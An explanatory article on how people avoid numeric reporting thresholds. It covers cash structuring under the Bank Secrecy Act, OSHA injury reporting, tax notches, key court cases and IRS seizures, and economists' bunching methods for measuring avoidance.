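# Structuring and Threshold Evasion under Numeric Reporting Rules

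## How a numeric reporting threshold works and why people avoid it

Many laws require someone to report an event to the authorities once it reaches a stated size. Banks report large cash deposits, employers report injuries that put workers in hospital, and developers of the most advanced AI systems must now report certain failures. The number at which the duty begins is the threshold. Anyone who knows the threshold knows what to report and how large an event can grow before a report is due.

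In the United States, a bank must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. *Notice to Customers*, a leaflet from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), describes a man named John who has sold his truck for $15,000 in cash. John knows that depositing the whole sum will lead to a report, so he deposits $7,500 in the morning and the other $7,500 later that day with a different employee. The money is legal, and a report would not have stopped him from depositing it. FinCEN still gives the case as an example of structuring, which means breaking up or arranging conduct so that no single unit reaches the threshold, in order to avoid the report. Structuring cash transactions is itself a crime.

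### Why lawmakers choose numbers

The "more than $10,000" cash reporting threshold is a bright-line rule, which means anyone can check whether it applies against a stated number or fact. A standard requires judgement, such as whether a loss is "material" or an injury is "serious". Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared their costs. Rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more afterwards, when people have to work out what the law requires and courts have to apply it to past conduct. Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out how it applies to what they are planning. A bank clerk can apply the cash rule by counting, and an examiner can check the clerk's work by counting again. But any number will catch some harmless events and miss some harmful ones, and people who want to stay outside the rule can find the threshold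 as easily as people who want to obey it.

People want to stay outside a reporting rule because its burden begins abruptly at the threshold. Economists call such a threshold a notch, meaning a point where crossing by a small amount causes a sudden jump in cost. The tax scholar Shaviro (2010) gives the hypothetical example of a 10% tax on the entire income of anyone who earns $100,000 or more. Someone who earns $99,999.99 owes nothing, but one more cent of income brings a $10,000 tax bill. Everyone who earns between $100,000 and about $111,000 ends up with less than the person who stopped a cent short, so nobody free to choose would settle in that range.

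Real tax codes contain milder versions. Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, describes a US credit for retirement saving under which a married couple could lose $600 when their income rose from $30,000 to $30,001. Legislators can smooth such a notch by withdrawing the credit gradually, but reporting duties are harder to smooth. Slemrod's example is Schedule M-3, a detailed reconciliation of accounts that only US corporations with more than $10 million in assets must file. He considers notches inevitable for duties of this kind because a company either files the schedule or does not. The cash rule works the same way, requiring a full report at $10,001 but none at $10,000. The usual statistical sign of avoidance is what economists call bunching, an unusual concentration of cases just below such a threshold.

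### The five parts of a trigger

A reporting trigger has several parts, and the number is only one of them. An example is the injury rule of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, which appears as *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye* in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The unit of account, meaning the thing compared with the threshold, is one work-related incident. The quantity measured is the count of employees whom a hospital formally admits for care or treatment, and the threshold number is one. The person who must report is the employer. The reporting clock, meaning the time allowed and the event that starts it, runs for 24 hours from when the employer learns of the admission. People can respond to each of these parts in different ways.

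Splitting a sum avoids a threshold when the parts are counted separately. For cash, eCFR's *Aggregation* adds up everything one person pays in, or takes out, during one business day at all of a bank's domestic branches, provided the bank knows that the transactions belong together. John's plan to make two deposits therefore succeeds only if the bank fails to connect them. In another FinCEN example, Jane cashes a $9,000 cheque on Monday and a second one on Tuesday, so the two are counted separately. Slemrod gives a similar example from housing. In one zone of Jerusalem in 2010, the municipal tax on a flat jumped by about 1,680 shekels a year once the flat exceeded 120 square metres. He had heard that some people bought two adjacent flats below the limit and knocked down the walls between them.

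People can also avoid a threshold honestly, by changing what it measures. The US Gas Guzzler Tax rises in steps as a car's fuel economy falls, by as much as $1,300 at a single step, so a carmaker whose model just misses a lower tax gains by improving its fuel economy slightly. Under a reporting rule, lawmakers often hoped for this kind of response. For example, an employer who prevents injuries by putting a guard on a machine has none to report.

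Reclassification targets the quantity measured by describing an event so that it falls in a category with no duty to report, or a lighter one. Slemrod recounts that when Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, the market soon offered a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered seats in the back. The injury rule also leaves room for reclassification, because a hospital stay for observation or diagnostic testing alone does not count. A legal note on JD Supra urged employers to learn which hospital visits are reportable, so as to avoid "unnecessary and costly reports". This is ordinary legal advice, and it shows that the duty to report can depend on whether a hospital records "treatment" or "observation".

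People can also avoid a rule by changing when something happens. When the top US income tax rate rose between 1992 and 1993, Wall Street firms that had been paying a third of their bonuses at the end of the year and two thirds at the start of the next reversed the proportions, which required no change in the work behind the bonuses. Under the injury rule, the employer's 24 hours to report start when the employer or any of its agents learns of the reportable event, which limits the benefit of not asking. But a hospital admission counts only if it comes within 24 hours of the incident, so the employer does not have to report the admission of a worker who enters hospital on the third day, whatever the reason for the delay.

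Finally, people can move the activity to someone the reporting duty does not cover. Many countries require a firm to register for value-added tax only above a certain turnover. In Japan, where small firms could opt for a favourable version of the tax, a study that Slemrod cites found that firms bunched just below the size limit. Even where everyone is covered, it may be unclear who "the person who must report" is. A FinCEN ruling concerns a customer who gives $7,000 in cash to each of two agents of one money-transfer company on the same day, for the same recipient. Neither agent knows about the other, but the company knows about both. Whether the $14,000 total counts as exceeding the threshold depends on whether the rule looks to the agents' knowledge or the company's.

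Slemrod has proposed that people shift the timing of transactions most readily, change the accounting or the label less readily, and change real activity, such as work and saving, least readily. He says that much of the evidence from taxation fits this ordering, though a satisfactory explanation is still missing. If reporting duties follow the same pattern, a new threshold should lead people to delay or relabel events sooner than reduce their size.

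### When splitting pays

A simple model shows what goes into the decision. Suppose a report costs the person C, counting the paperwork, the attention and whatever may follow from the attention. Staying under the threshold takes n pieces, and each piece beyond the first costs k in trouble and delay. The authorities detect the split with probability p and then impose a penalty F. Splitting pays when

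(n − 1)k + pF < C.

The left side is the cost of the extra pieces plus the expected penalty. Suppose C is 100, k is 5, n is 3 and p is 0.1. The two extra pieces cost 10 and the expected penalty is 0.1F, so splitting costs less than reporting when 10 + 0.1F is less than 100, or when F is below 900. If the authorities also make a detected splitter file the report, the expected cost rises by pC, or 10, and the break-even penalty drops to 800.

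The size of the event determines the smallest n that avoids a report. John's $15,000 needs two pieces. Bob, a third character in FinCEN's leaflet, has $24,000 from illegal activities and could manage with three, but he buys wire transfers in $6,000 instalments, which makes four, and sometimes skips a day. In the model's terms, he accepts a little more k in the hope of a lower p. Very large events are harder to hide this way. With the values above, the extra trouble of 21 pieces would use up the whole 100, so splitting would not be worthwhile even without a penalty. This protection depends on k and disappears where dividing an event is almost no trouble.

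Using more pieces may also raise the chance of discovery. If each piece carries an independent 5% risk, the chance that the authorities notice at least one is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 14% for three pieces and 40% for ten. The break-even penalty then falls from roughly 630 at three pieces to under 140 at ten.

When n is 1, the condition becomes pF < C, which describes a person who splits nothing and doesn't report. The law firm Haynes Boone, writing about the first year of OSHA's current rule, put the penalty for an unreported severe injury at up to $7,000 and mentioned one employer who had to pay $70,000 for a wilful failure. At an assumed 10% chance of detection, these figures, which are now old, give expected penalties of up to $700 and $7,000. An employer who thinks an inspection would cost more than that has a financial reason not to report.

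C varies a great deal from person to person. US law does not generally forbid handling large amounts of cash, and the bank files its report whatever the customer's reasons, so for most customers a report means little more than showing identification. For Bob it means the risk of an investigation. The model therefore predicts that a threshold will lose reports on the very people the authorities most want to know about. It explains John less well, because he had nothing to hide, though he may have overestimated what a report would do to him. Some people also don't make the calculation the model assumes. Slemrod summarises research from Pakistan in which many wage earners had incomes just above a tax notch, where they would have been better off earning less, while the self-employed were more responsive.

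### Evasion, lawful adjustment and coverage gaps

A customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday leaves almost the same record as Jane with her two cheques. The examination manual of the FFIEC, the council of US banking regulators, warns bank staff against assuming that such a customer is structuring. A shop might take in that much cash every two days. The shop and Jane differ in their purpose, so the US Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* applies to acts done "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements".

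Many rules allow a person to stay below the line deliberately, and this is lawful adjustment. The classic statement comes from Justice Holmes, writing for the US Supreme Court in *Superior Oil v. Mississippi* (1930). The company sold gasoline to shrimp packers at their wharves in Mississippi. It had each buyer's boat master sign a document naming a destination in Louisiana, hoping the sale would count as interstate commerce and escape Mississippi's tax. Holmes found the wish to avoid the tax immaterial, because the meaning of a line in the law is that "you intentionally may go as close to it as you can" without passing it. The company still lost, because the packers already had the gasoline and could do what they liked with it, and the document changed only how the sale was described.

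In *Bullen v. Wisconsin* (1916), an earlier inheritance-tax case, the US Supreme Court said that an act can be an evasion if it falls on the wrong side of the line set by the law's policy, even if the law's wording is less clear. Applying a bright-line rule may therefore still take some judgement near the line. A legislature can also remove the freedom that Holmes described by making purpose part of the offence, as Congress did for cash reports, so splitting may be a crime under one threshold and legal under another.

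In a coverage gap, an event goes unreported because the rule does not cover it, not because anyone has evaded the rule. OSHA's injury rule had a large gap for decades. Employers originally had to report an accident only if it killed a worker or put five in hospital. OSHA's *Reporting of Fatality or Multiple Hospitalization Incidents* (1994) lowered the five to three, but an accident that maimed two workers still did not have to be reported. Under the present rule, described in OSHA's *Reporting Fatalities and Severe Injuries/Illnesses*, employers must report the hospitalisation of even one worker, and every amputation or loss of an eye. In 2015, the rule's first year, employers reported 10,388 severe injuries, including 2,644 amputations (OSHA, 2016). Few of these would have met the old test of three workers in hospital, and employers who did not report injuries below that threshold before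 2015 had broken no reporting rule.

Some employers also deliberately evaded the rule that year. *OSHA Report Reveals Manufacturers' Attempts To Cover Up Severe Injuries*, on the trade site Manufacturing.net, describes a manufacturer whose staffing agency had reported the amputation of a worker's finger. When inspectors arrived, the manufacturer closed the interior doors, parked forklifts in front of them, turned off the lights and told the workers to be quiet. OSHA estimated that half of all severe injuries in 2015 went unreported even under the new rule. Concealment probably explains only part of that half, since some employers may not have known they had to report. OSHA was also looking for ways to inform small employers of the duty, and the statistics don't show whether a firm hid an injury or had never heard of the rule.

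Only evaders deserve blame, and raising p or F affects only them. In lawful adjustment, F is zero and only the cost of rearranging matters, so lawmakers must redefine the unit, the category or the persons covered, or else accept the result. In a coverage gap, nobody has made a choice that a penalty could influence, so the remedy is to lower the threshold or widen the category, which brings in more reports to read. For cash, however, the pressure is now to raise the $10,000 threshold, which dates from 1970. Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, reported calls in Congress to do so, and by September 2026 the Treasury was considering it, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). Lowering the threshold to $5,000 would be a poor way to stop John, because banks would file reports on many more honest customers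 and he would need only one more trip to the bank.

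## Splitting cash deposits under the $10,000 line

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 to help investigators follow cash through the banks, and the Treasury set the $10,000 threshold by regulation two years later. A bank that takes in or pays out more than $10,000 in cash must send FinCEN a currency transaction report within 15 days. The report gives the amount and identifies the person at the counter and the person whose money it is. Staff must check an identity document and record its details, and FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* explains that they may not just write "known customer".

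The same-day aggregation rule, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, combines a customer's cash deposits from one day, so splitting a deposit across two trips does not avoid the threshold. Sending an employee with the second deposit doesn't help, because the rule also counts transactions made on the customer's behalf. However, the rule counts cash in and cash out separately, so a customer who deposits $9,000 in the morning and withdraws $9,000 that afternoon stays under the threshold.

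The requirement that the bank have "knowledge" of the link matters most when little on the face of the deposits connects them. A bank can hardly claim ignorance of the total when all the cash goes into one account, but it may honestly not know when three people pay into three accounts for the same owner. Casinos have less room to claim ignorance because under their version of the rule, *§ 1021.313 Aggregation*, a casino counts as knowing whatever any employee knows in the course of the job, including what the employee learns from examining its books and logs. The bank rule does not contain this provision.

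Aggregation also covers only one business day and one bank. Beyond those limits the law relies on the structuring offence, section 5324 of title 31 of the US Code. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the federal bank regulators, defines structuring as conducting cash transactions in any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days and in any manner, for the purpose of evading the currency report. The total need not pass $10,000 at any one bank on any one day. Section 5324 also covers attempts, people who help, and anyone who causes a bank to leave out a report or file a false one. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, which the US Code raises to ten if the offender was breaking another federal law at the same time or the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more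 than $100,000 in twelve months.

Banks help to detect the offence by filing suspicious activity reports. A bank must file one when one or more transactions total at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed them to evade the currency report. It generally has 30 days to file after first detecting the facts, or 60 if it cannot yet identify a suspect, and it may not tell the customer about the report. Because this test depends on judgment as well as a dollar amount, a customer cannot calculate how to stay below it, as they could with the currency report's fixed threshold.

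### $27,000 deposited in five ways

Suppose the owner of a restaurant has $27,000 in cash from lawful sales. The table shows what follows from five ways of depositing it.

| How the cash arrives | Currency transaction report | Suspicious activity report | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deposit of $27,000 | The bank files one | Only if something else looks wrong | None |
| Three deposits of $9,000 at one branch on one day | The bank files one for $27,000, if it knows the deposits belong together | The bank files if it has reason to suspect evasion | Structuring, if she split the money to avoid the report |
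| $9,000 at each of three branches of one bank on one day | The same | The same | The same |
| $9,000 on each of three business days | None | The same | The same |
| $9,000 at each of three banks on one day | None | Each bank decides from what it can see | The same |

If the owner deposits the $27,000 all at once, the bank files a currency transaction report and she only has to show her driving licence. Using three branches does not change the bank's duty, because all its domestic branches count as one, though the bank may be more likely to miss the connection between the deposits. If she splits the money to avoid the report and the bank files one anyway, she has still committed an offence, because the law covers attempts. The bank may then also have to file a suspicious activity report on the same money.

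Spreading the money over three days keeps each day's total under $10,000 only if all three are business days. Banks must treat a deposit made at night, on a weekend or on a holiday as received on the next business day. If an owner leaves $9,000 in the night safe on Saturday, another $9,000 on Sunday and deposits the last $9,000 on Monday, the bank must count all $27,000 as deposited on Monday and report it.

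Structuring is harder for the authorities to detect when the deposits are split among three banks. Each bank receives one $9,000 deposit, which is above the $5,000 minimum for a suspicious activity report but gives little reason for suspicion. No single bank has the records that would reveal the pattern.

If the restaurant takes in about $9,000 a day, the owner commits no crime by depositing it every evening.

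### Why Congress made splitting a crime

For its first sixteen years, the Bank Secrecy Act required banks to report large cash transactions but did not make it an offence for customers to split them to avoid a report. Drug organisations exploited this by sending couriers, whom investigators called smurfs, from bank to bank to buy cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. Prosecutors charged some customers who split transactions under general laws against concealing facts from the government or causing someone else to break a duty, but appeals courts disagreed about whether those laws applied. In *United States v. Anzalone* (1985), the federal appeals court in Boston threw out a conviction because the reporting law had not given the customer fair warning that splitting was criminal.

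Congress closed the gap in the Money Laundering Control Act of 1986, under which a customer could be guilty even if no bank had broken a rule. The Senate committee's report gave the example of someone who uses $18,000 in cash to buy two $9,000 cashier's cheques, at two banks or on two days, so that no bank has to report.

It was unclear how much a customer had to know to be guilty of structuring. In 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a casino in Reno, Nevada, and came back a week later with $100,000 in cash towards the debt. The casino told him that it would have to report a cash payment of more than $10,000, then lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks. The banks told him that they would have to report too, so he bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each, all from different banks. A jury convicted him of structuring.

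The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in January 1994 by five votes to four. The penalty section at the time punished only a person "willfully violating" the law. Justice Ginsburg wrote for the majority that the government therefore had to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal, not just that he knew banks had a duty to report. She reasoned that splitting cash is not so obviously wicked that anyone who does it must know it is a crime. Her examples included a small business owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week to lower the chance of a tax audit, and people who fear burglars or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. Justice Blackmun dissented, arguing that ignorance of the law is ordinarily no excuse and that a man who went from bank to bank to prevent reports had acted willfully in any normal sense.

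Congress sided with the dissent within nine months. The Riegle Community Development and Regulatory Improvement Act, which became law in September 1994, gave structuring a separate penalty clause that omitted the word "willfully". TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) lists the three things the government must now prove: that the person structured transactions, knew that banks must report cash above $10,000, and intended to evade that report. The government no longer has to prove that the person knew structuring was illegal, and the money may come from a lawful source.

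Because of the second element, a bank teller who tries to help by explaining the report can put a customer at risk. A customer who has never heard of the report and deposits $9,000 at a time commits no offence. If a teller explains the report and the customer then takes back $3,000 of a $12,000 deposit, it is easy to prove that the customer knew about the report and nearly as easy to prove that they meant to avoid it.

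### The IRS seizures

Because the offence depends on purpose, a shopkeeper who banks $9,000 a day for ordinary reasons should be safe. But in the early 2010s, criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) often learned a depositor's reasons only after the government had acted, which was too late for this protection to work.

The agents were using civil forfeiture, which lets the government take property linked to an offence without having to convict or even charge its owner. Agents need probable cause to obtain a seizure warrant. To keep the money, the government must show that a violation more likely than not occurred, a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction. TIGTA found that the agents relied mainly on patterns of bank transactions to establish probable cause. They generally interviewed the owners only after seizing the money,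 to ask why the owners had banked that way and whether they knew the law.

The inspector general's staff reviewed a sample of 278 investigations. In 231 of them (83%), the money had a legal source and the reviewers found no tax violation, according to ABA Banking Journal (2017), a bankers' trade magazine. The government kept $17.1 million in those cases, or about $74,000 a case. Another 7.5% of the investigations involved legal money with a tax violation, and 9.4% involved illegal activity or an illegal source.

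Agents advised people of their rights, such as the right to remain silent, in five of 229 interviews. In 202, they failed to properly explain matters such as the purpose of the interview. Owners offered a realistic defence or explanation in 54 investigations, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that the investigators had considered it. In 37 cases, the government appeared to have offered not to prosecute the owner in return for settling the forfeiture.

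A case outside the audit illustrates such an explanation. In 2013 the IRS took more than $35,000 from the account of Terry Dehko, who ran a supermarket in Fraser, Michigan. His insurance covered only $10,000 of cash on the premises, so his staff had a good reason to deposit the takings before they reached that amount. The government dropped the case later that year.

A legal source doesn't prove innocence, and some of the 231 owners had probably split their deposits on purpose, as John did with the money from his truck. Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* quotes Richard Weber, the head of the investigators, as replying that the Act "does not differentiate between legal or illegal sources". He was right about the offence, but the inspector general objected that Congress had created the reports to expose other crimes, and that the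 agency's own manual gave the same aim for its seizures. The sample also came from cases in which structuring was the main ground for taking the money. Where agents could prove drug dealing, they would often have had other grounds, so the 83% doesn't measure the share of all structurers whose money is clean.

The policy had changed by the time the audit appeared. In October 2014, the same month the *New York Times* reported on the seizures, the IRS announced that it would stop pursuing money from legal sources in cases that involved only structuring, unless the circumstances were unusual and a senior official approved. The Justice Department announced a similar policy in March 2015. TIGTA counted 241 investigations with civil seizures for structuring in fiscal year 2012, 227 in 2013, 171 in 2014 and 22 in 2015. The numbers were falling before the change, but the drop of nearly 90% in the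 last year is much too steep to be a continuation of the earlier decline.

Congress then wrote the policy into law with the Taxpayer First Act of 2019, which allows the IRS to seize property for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal some other crime. The IRS must try to notify the owners within 30 days, and an owner who asks for a court hearing must get one within another 30 days. These limits apply only to the IRS. Congress did not change the offence, so a person who splits lawful money to avoid a report can still go to prison.

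A run of deposits just under $10,000 was an obvious reason to file a suspicious activity report, and filing too many reports was less risky for a bank than filing too few. In October 2025 FinCEN and the bank regulators stated that transactions at or near $10,000 do not by themselves oblige a bank to file. The obligation arises when the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer is trying to evade the currency report. They also said that a bank does not have to document a decision not to file. When FinCEN announced the guidance, Treasury official John Hurley said the department wanted to "de-prioritize low-value activity".

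The guidance changed no legal duty, as stated at the start. In practice, it should keep reports on some shopkeepers out of a government database. It should also help careful structurers who say nothing suspicious to the teller, because it doesn't specify how regular a pattern of deposits must be before the pattern alone gives a bank reason to suspect structuring. If banks don't record why they chose not to file a report, outsiders will find it hard to tell later whether those decisions were right.

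### What inflation has done to the threshold

The Treasury has never adjusted the $10,000 threshold for inflation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, calculated that $10,000 in 1972 had the purchasing power of about $72,880 in 2023. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the Supreme Court accepted the reporting rule in the 1970s on the grounds that such transactions were "abnormally large".

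The number of currency reports has risen by about 62% since fiscal year 2002, and GAO thinks inflation may be part of the reason. If the threshold had kept up with prices, banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports in every year since 2014. Inflation has also brought more honest people close to the threshold. A shop that banked $9,000 a day in 1972 was a large business, but a busy restaurant may take that much now, and its owner's deposits look like structuring.

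Law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4% of the cash transaction reports filed from 2014 through 2023, according to regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024), a summary of the auditor's findings. This is good evidence that the system collects far more reports than investigators use, but weaker evidence that the rest are worthless. Nobody knows at the time of a deposit which customers will later become suspects, and the reporting requirement may keep some criminals from using banks at all.

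An earlier GAO study reported FinCEN's estimate that doubling the thresholds for both kinds of report would have removed 65% of currency reports and 21% of suspicious activity reports in 2018. About two thirds of currency reports therefore concerned sums between $10,000 and $20,000. Law enforcement agencies told GAO that they were generally concerned about losing reports. Settling the dispute would require knowing whether the reports investigators actually use mostly concern large or small sums, which neither percentage shows.

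Two bills would raise the currency threshold from $10,000 to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years, according to ABA Banking Journal. Senators Tim Scott and John Kennedy, with seven colleagues, introduced the Streamline Act in October 2025. ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) reports that it would also raise the minimum for certain suspicious activity reports from $5,000 to $10,000, and for others from $2,000 to $3,000. The House bill is H.R. 1799, the *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026). Its sponsor, Barry Loudermilk, argued in *Rep. Loudermilk on Committee Advancing Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026) that Congress had meant to monitor "significant and unusual" transactions and that the old threshold now covers common ones. The House committee sent the bill to the full House with an amendment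 in March 2026.

If the bills raised the threshold to $30,000, the restaurant owner in the example could deposit her $27,000 at once without a report, and most people in her position would have no reason to split their deposits. The change would also help a criminal with $90,000, who could stay within the threshold by making three deposits instead of nine, which would be less trouble and give tellers fewer chances to notice. Even so, $30,000 is well under half of the 1972 threshold in 2023 dollars.

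The Treasury could raise the threshold without Congress, since it set the number by regulation. According to Roland, FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told lawmakers in July 2026 that senior officials might do so, although a related proposed rule had not included the change. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was working on higher thresholds for both kinds of report, tied to how long a bank has known the customer. PYMNTS reported that the aim was to reduce the burden on community banks. Such a threshold would spare long-established shops, but it might also make old accounts valuable to people with cash to hide, since they could deposit more than a new customer could without triggering a report.

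### The border orders

While Congress and the Treasury discussed raising the national threshold, FinCEN imposed a much lower one along part of the Mexican border. The Bank Secrecy Act allows temporary orders that add reporting duties in a particular area. In March 2025 FinCEN ordered money-transfer firms and currency exchanges in seven counties of California and Texas to report cash transactions of more than $200 and identify the customers. The inflation-adjusted figure of $72,880 is more than 360 times that threshold. The structuring offence in the US Code also covers these orders, so a customer who split $300 into two transfers to avoid the report could commit the same federal crime as one who split $27,000.

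FinCEN has since revised and reissued the order several times. *Border Bucks Beware*, a summary of the September 2025 version, reports that the threshold rose from $200 to $1,000. The newest version, from September 2026, covers cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000 at certain businesses in Texas and New Mexico (Blankenship, 2026, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*).

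Businesses in California and Texas sued, and district courts in both states issued preliminary injunctions against enforcement. A panel of the federal appeals court for the western states upheld the California injunction by two votes to one. *9th Circuit upholds injunction against cash transaction reporting order* (2026), by the Identity Project, a civil liberties group that opposes the order, summarises the ruling. The majority held that FinCEN had skipped the required public notice and comment and had failed to consider the order's effect on the firms it covered. Compliance costs would probably put those firms out of business, and their customers would probably go to firms in counties outside the order, where the same transfer needed no such report. The judges did not decide whether the order was also an unreasonable search. The government's appeal in the Texas case was still pending on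 1 September 2026.

A customer can avoid the order without splitting a $1,500 transfer by driving to the next county, where the order does not apply. It would be hard to prove from a receipt issued there that the customer had a purpose the structuring offence covers.

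## Measuring avoidance by counting cases just under a cutoff

Economists use bunching estimation to measure how much people avoid crossing a threshold. They compare the number of cases just below the threshold with the number they would expect there if it did not exist. With thousands of receipts, they can see that more customers stayed under the threshold than expected, even though a single receipt rarely proves why a customer did so.

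The method comes from research on taxes. Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, applied it to kinks in the US income tax, which are incomes where the rate on the next dollar changes but the total bill does not jump. He found clear bunching at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for low earners, but only among the self-employed. A simple model of tax evasion could account for this bunching. He also found bunching at the income where tax first becomes due, but at no other kink. Someone who goes slightly past a kink loses almost nothing, so most people have little reason to stop there.

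A notch gives taxpayers a much stronger reason to stay below a threshold than a kink does. Kleven and Waseem's *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (2012; final version published in 2013 as *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*) studied about a million Pakistani tax returns a year from 2006 to 2008, under a schedule in which entering a higher bracket raised the tax rate on the whole income. In theory, a notch produces too many people just below the threshold and too few just above it, and the Pakistani returns showed both. When a 2008 reform in effect replaced the wage earners' notches with kinks, the bunching at the old thresholds disappeared.

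### From a count to a dollar figure

Suppose a duty applies to companies worth $75 million or more. The researcher sorts companies by value into bins of equal width, say $1 million, with no bin straddling the threshold. Avoidance may have distorted the counts near the threshold, so the researcher leaves out a window of bins around it and fits a smooth curve to the rest. Inside the window, the curve gives the expected number of companies in each bin without the duty. The excess below the threshold is the observed number minus the expected number, and the number of missing cases above it is the expected number minus the observed number.

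If the curve predicts 40 companies in each bin near the threshold, and the two bins just below it hold 55 and 60, the excess is 15 + 20 = 35. These 35 companies must have come from above the threshold, where the curve also predicts about 40 to a bin, so they would fill 35/40 = 0.875 of a bin. If the companies nearest the threshold were the ones that moved, they came from between $75 million and $75.875 million. The largest of them, which economists call the marginal firm, shed about $0.9 million. In symbols,

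Δ ≈ w × B / f,

where Δ is the marginal firm's reduction, w is the width of a bin, B is the excess and f is the expected number per bin.

Economists care about the marginal firm because shedding $0.9 million cost it about as much as the duty would have. Slightly larger companies found the duty cheaper than shrinking to get under the cutoff. A researcher who knows what it costs a company to shed $0.9 million can therefore estimate what the duty costs. Otherwise, the researcher knows only how much the firm shed.

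The calculation assumes that, without the duty, the number of companies would change smoothly around $75 million. If another law or a habit of rounding also affected the number of companies near that figure, the excess would include companies that had never considered the duty. The calculation also assumes that the curve is roughly flat near the threshold and that companies outside the window behave as if the threshold did not exist. Researchers can test the first assumption with data from before the duty began, when there should be no excess.

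The simple formula also assumes that every company near the threshold can respond, but many taxpayers in the Pakistani returns did not. As in Shaviro's hypothetical tax, nobody should choose an income in the range just above each notch. Yet those ranges still held 50 to 80% of the self-employed people that the curve predicted, and about 90% of the wage earners. People who had filed a return before were less likely to make this mistake, so ignorance of the notch is probably part of the explanation.

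Kleven and Waseem corrected for people who do not respond by dividing the excess by the share who do. If half the companies in the example cannot adjust, the 35 that did must have come from a range twice as wide, and the marginal firm shed $1.75 million. For the Pakistani wage earners, the correction multiplies the response by ten, so a small error in the estimated share has a large effect. If 92% of them were unresponsive instead of 90%, the multiplier would be 12.5. The correction is harder to make for reporting rules. Researchers can calculate from a tax schedule how much a person loses by crossing the cutoff, and so which incomes nobody should choose, but a reporting rule does not specify how much someone loses by having to report.

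### Public companies at the $75 million limit

Many US securities rules depend on a company's public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. The best-known limit is $75 million. Section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes companies pay an outside auditor to attest to their internal financial controls. Regulators repeatedly postponed this duty for companies under $75 million, and in 2010 Congress exempted them permanently. Smaller companies also have more time to file their reports. Float is measured on the last business day of the company's second fiscal quarter, so a company needs to be under the limit on only one day a year.

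Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, used a program to read the float from the front page of annual reports for 1993 to 2015. He kept companies with floats between $50 million and $150 million, sorted them into $1 million bins and left out a window from $66 million to $83 million. For the years from 2003, a curve fitted to the remaining bins predicted 1,121 observations (each one company in one year) between $66 million and $75 million. He found 1,272, an excess of 151. This excess is about 1.2 times the average expected count in the nine bins in that range, so the marginal firm cut its float by about $1.2 million.

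There was no excess at $75 million before 2003, which supports the assumption that the number has no significance of its own. Nearly all the later excess, 146 of the 151, came in 2003 to 2009. The estimate for 2010 to 2015 was 5, and the data ruled out an excess above 44. Dharmapala concluded that the bunching was modest and had faded, and he doubted claims that these rules now impose a heavy burden.

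Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory costs of being public*, examined the $75 million limit and two others, and their results sound very different. They put the cost of complying with the rules at 1.2% to 1.8% of market value for companies near the limits, and at 4.3% for the median US public company. An earlier version, *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2022), sets out the estimates for each limit:

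| Float limit | Years studied | What applies above it | Marginal firm's float without the limit | Net cost to that firm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | 1994–2007 | Fuller disclosure | $27 million | $26,000 |
| $75 million | 2003–2007 | Controls rules of section 404, earlier filing | $95 million | $122,000 |
| $700 million | 2012–2018 | Loss of reliefs for newly listed companies | $838 million | $713,000 |

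At the $75 million limit, Dharmapala estimates that the marginal firm sheds $1.2 million, while Ewens and colleagues estimate $20 million. Part of the gap arises because Ewens and colleagues stopped at 2007 for this limit, while Dharmapala's average includes six later years with almost no bunching. But even for 2003 to 2009, his estimate is only $1.6 million.

The two studies also measure the response differently. Share prices move, so a company cannot set its float exactly, and a cautious one may stop well short of the limit. Dharmapala counts how many extra companies lie below the limit, wherever in the window they stop. Ewens and colleagues instead plot the share of companies at or below each size, with and without the limit, and measure the area A between the two curves. They then calculate

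Δ = √(2A / f).

The area equals the total float that the companies shed. In the worked example, 35 companies shed between nothing and $0.875 million each, about $15.3 million in all, and the formula gives a Δ of √(30.6/40), or about $0.875 million. If each company had stopped $5 million lower for safety, the total would rise to about $190 million and Δ to about $3.1 million, with the same number of avoiders. Ewens and colleagues also scale up their estimates to account for companies that could not respond, as in the Pakistani study.

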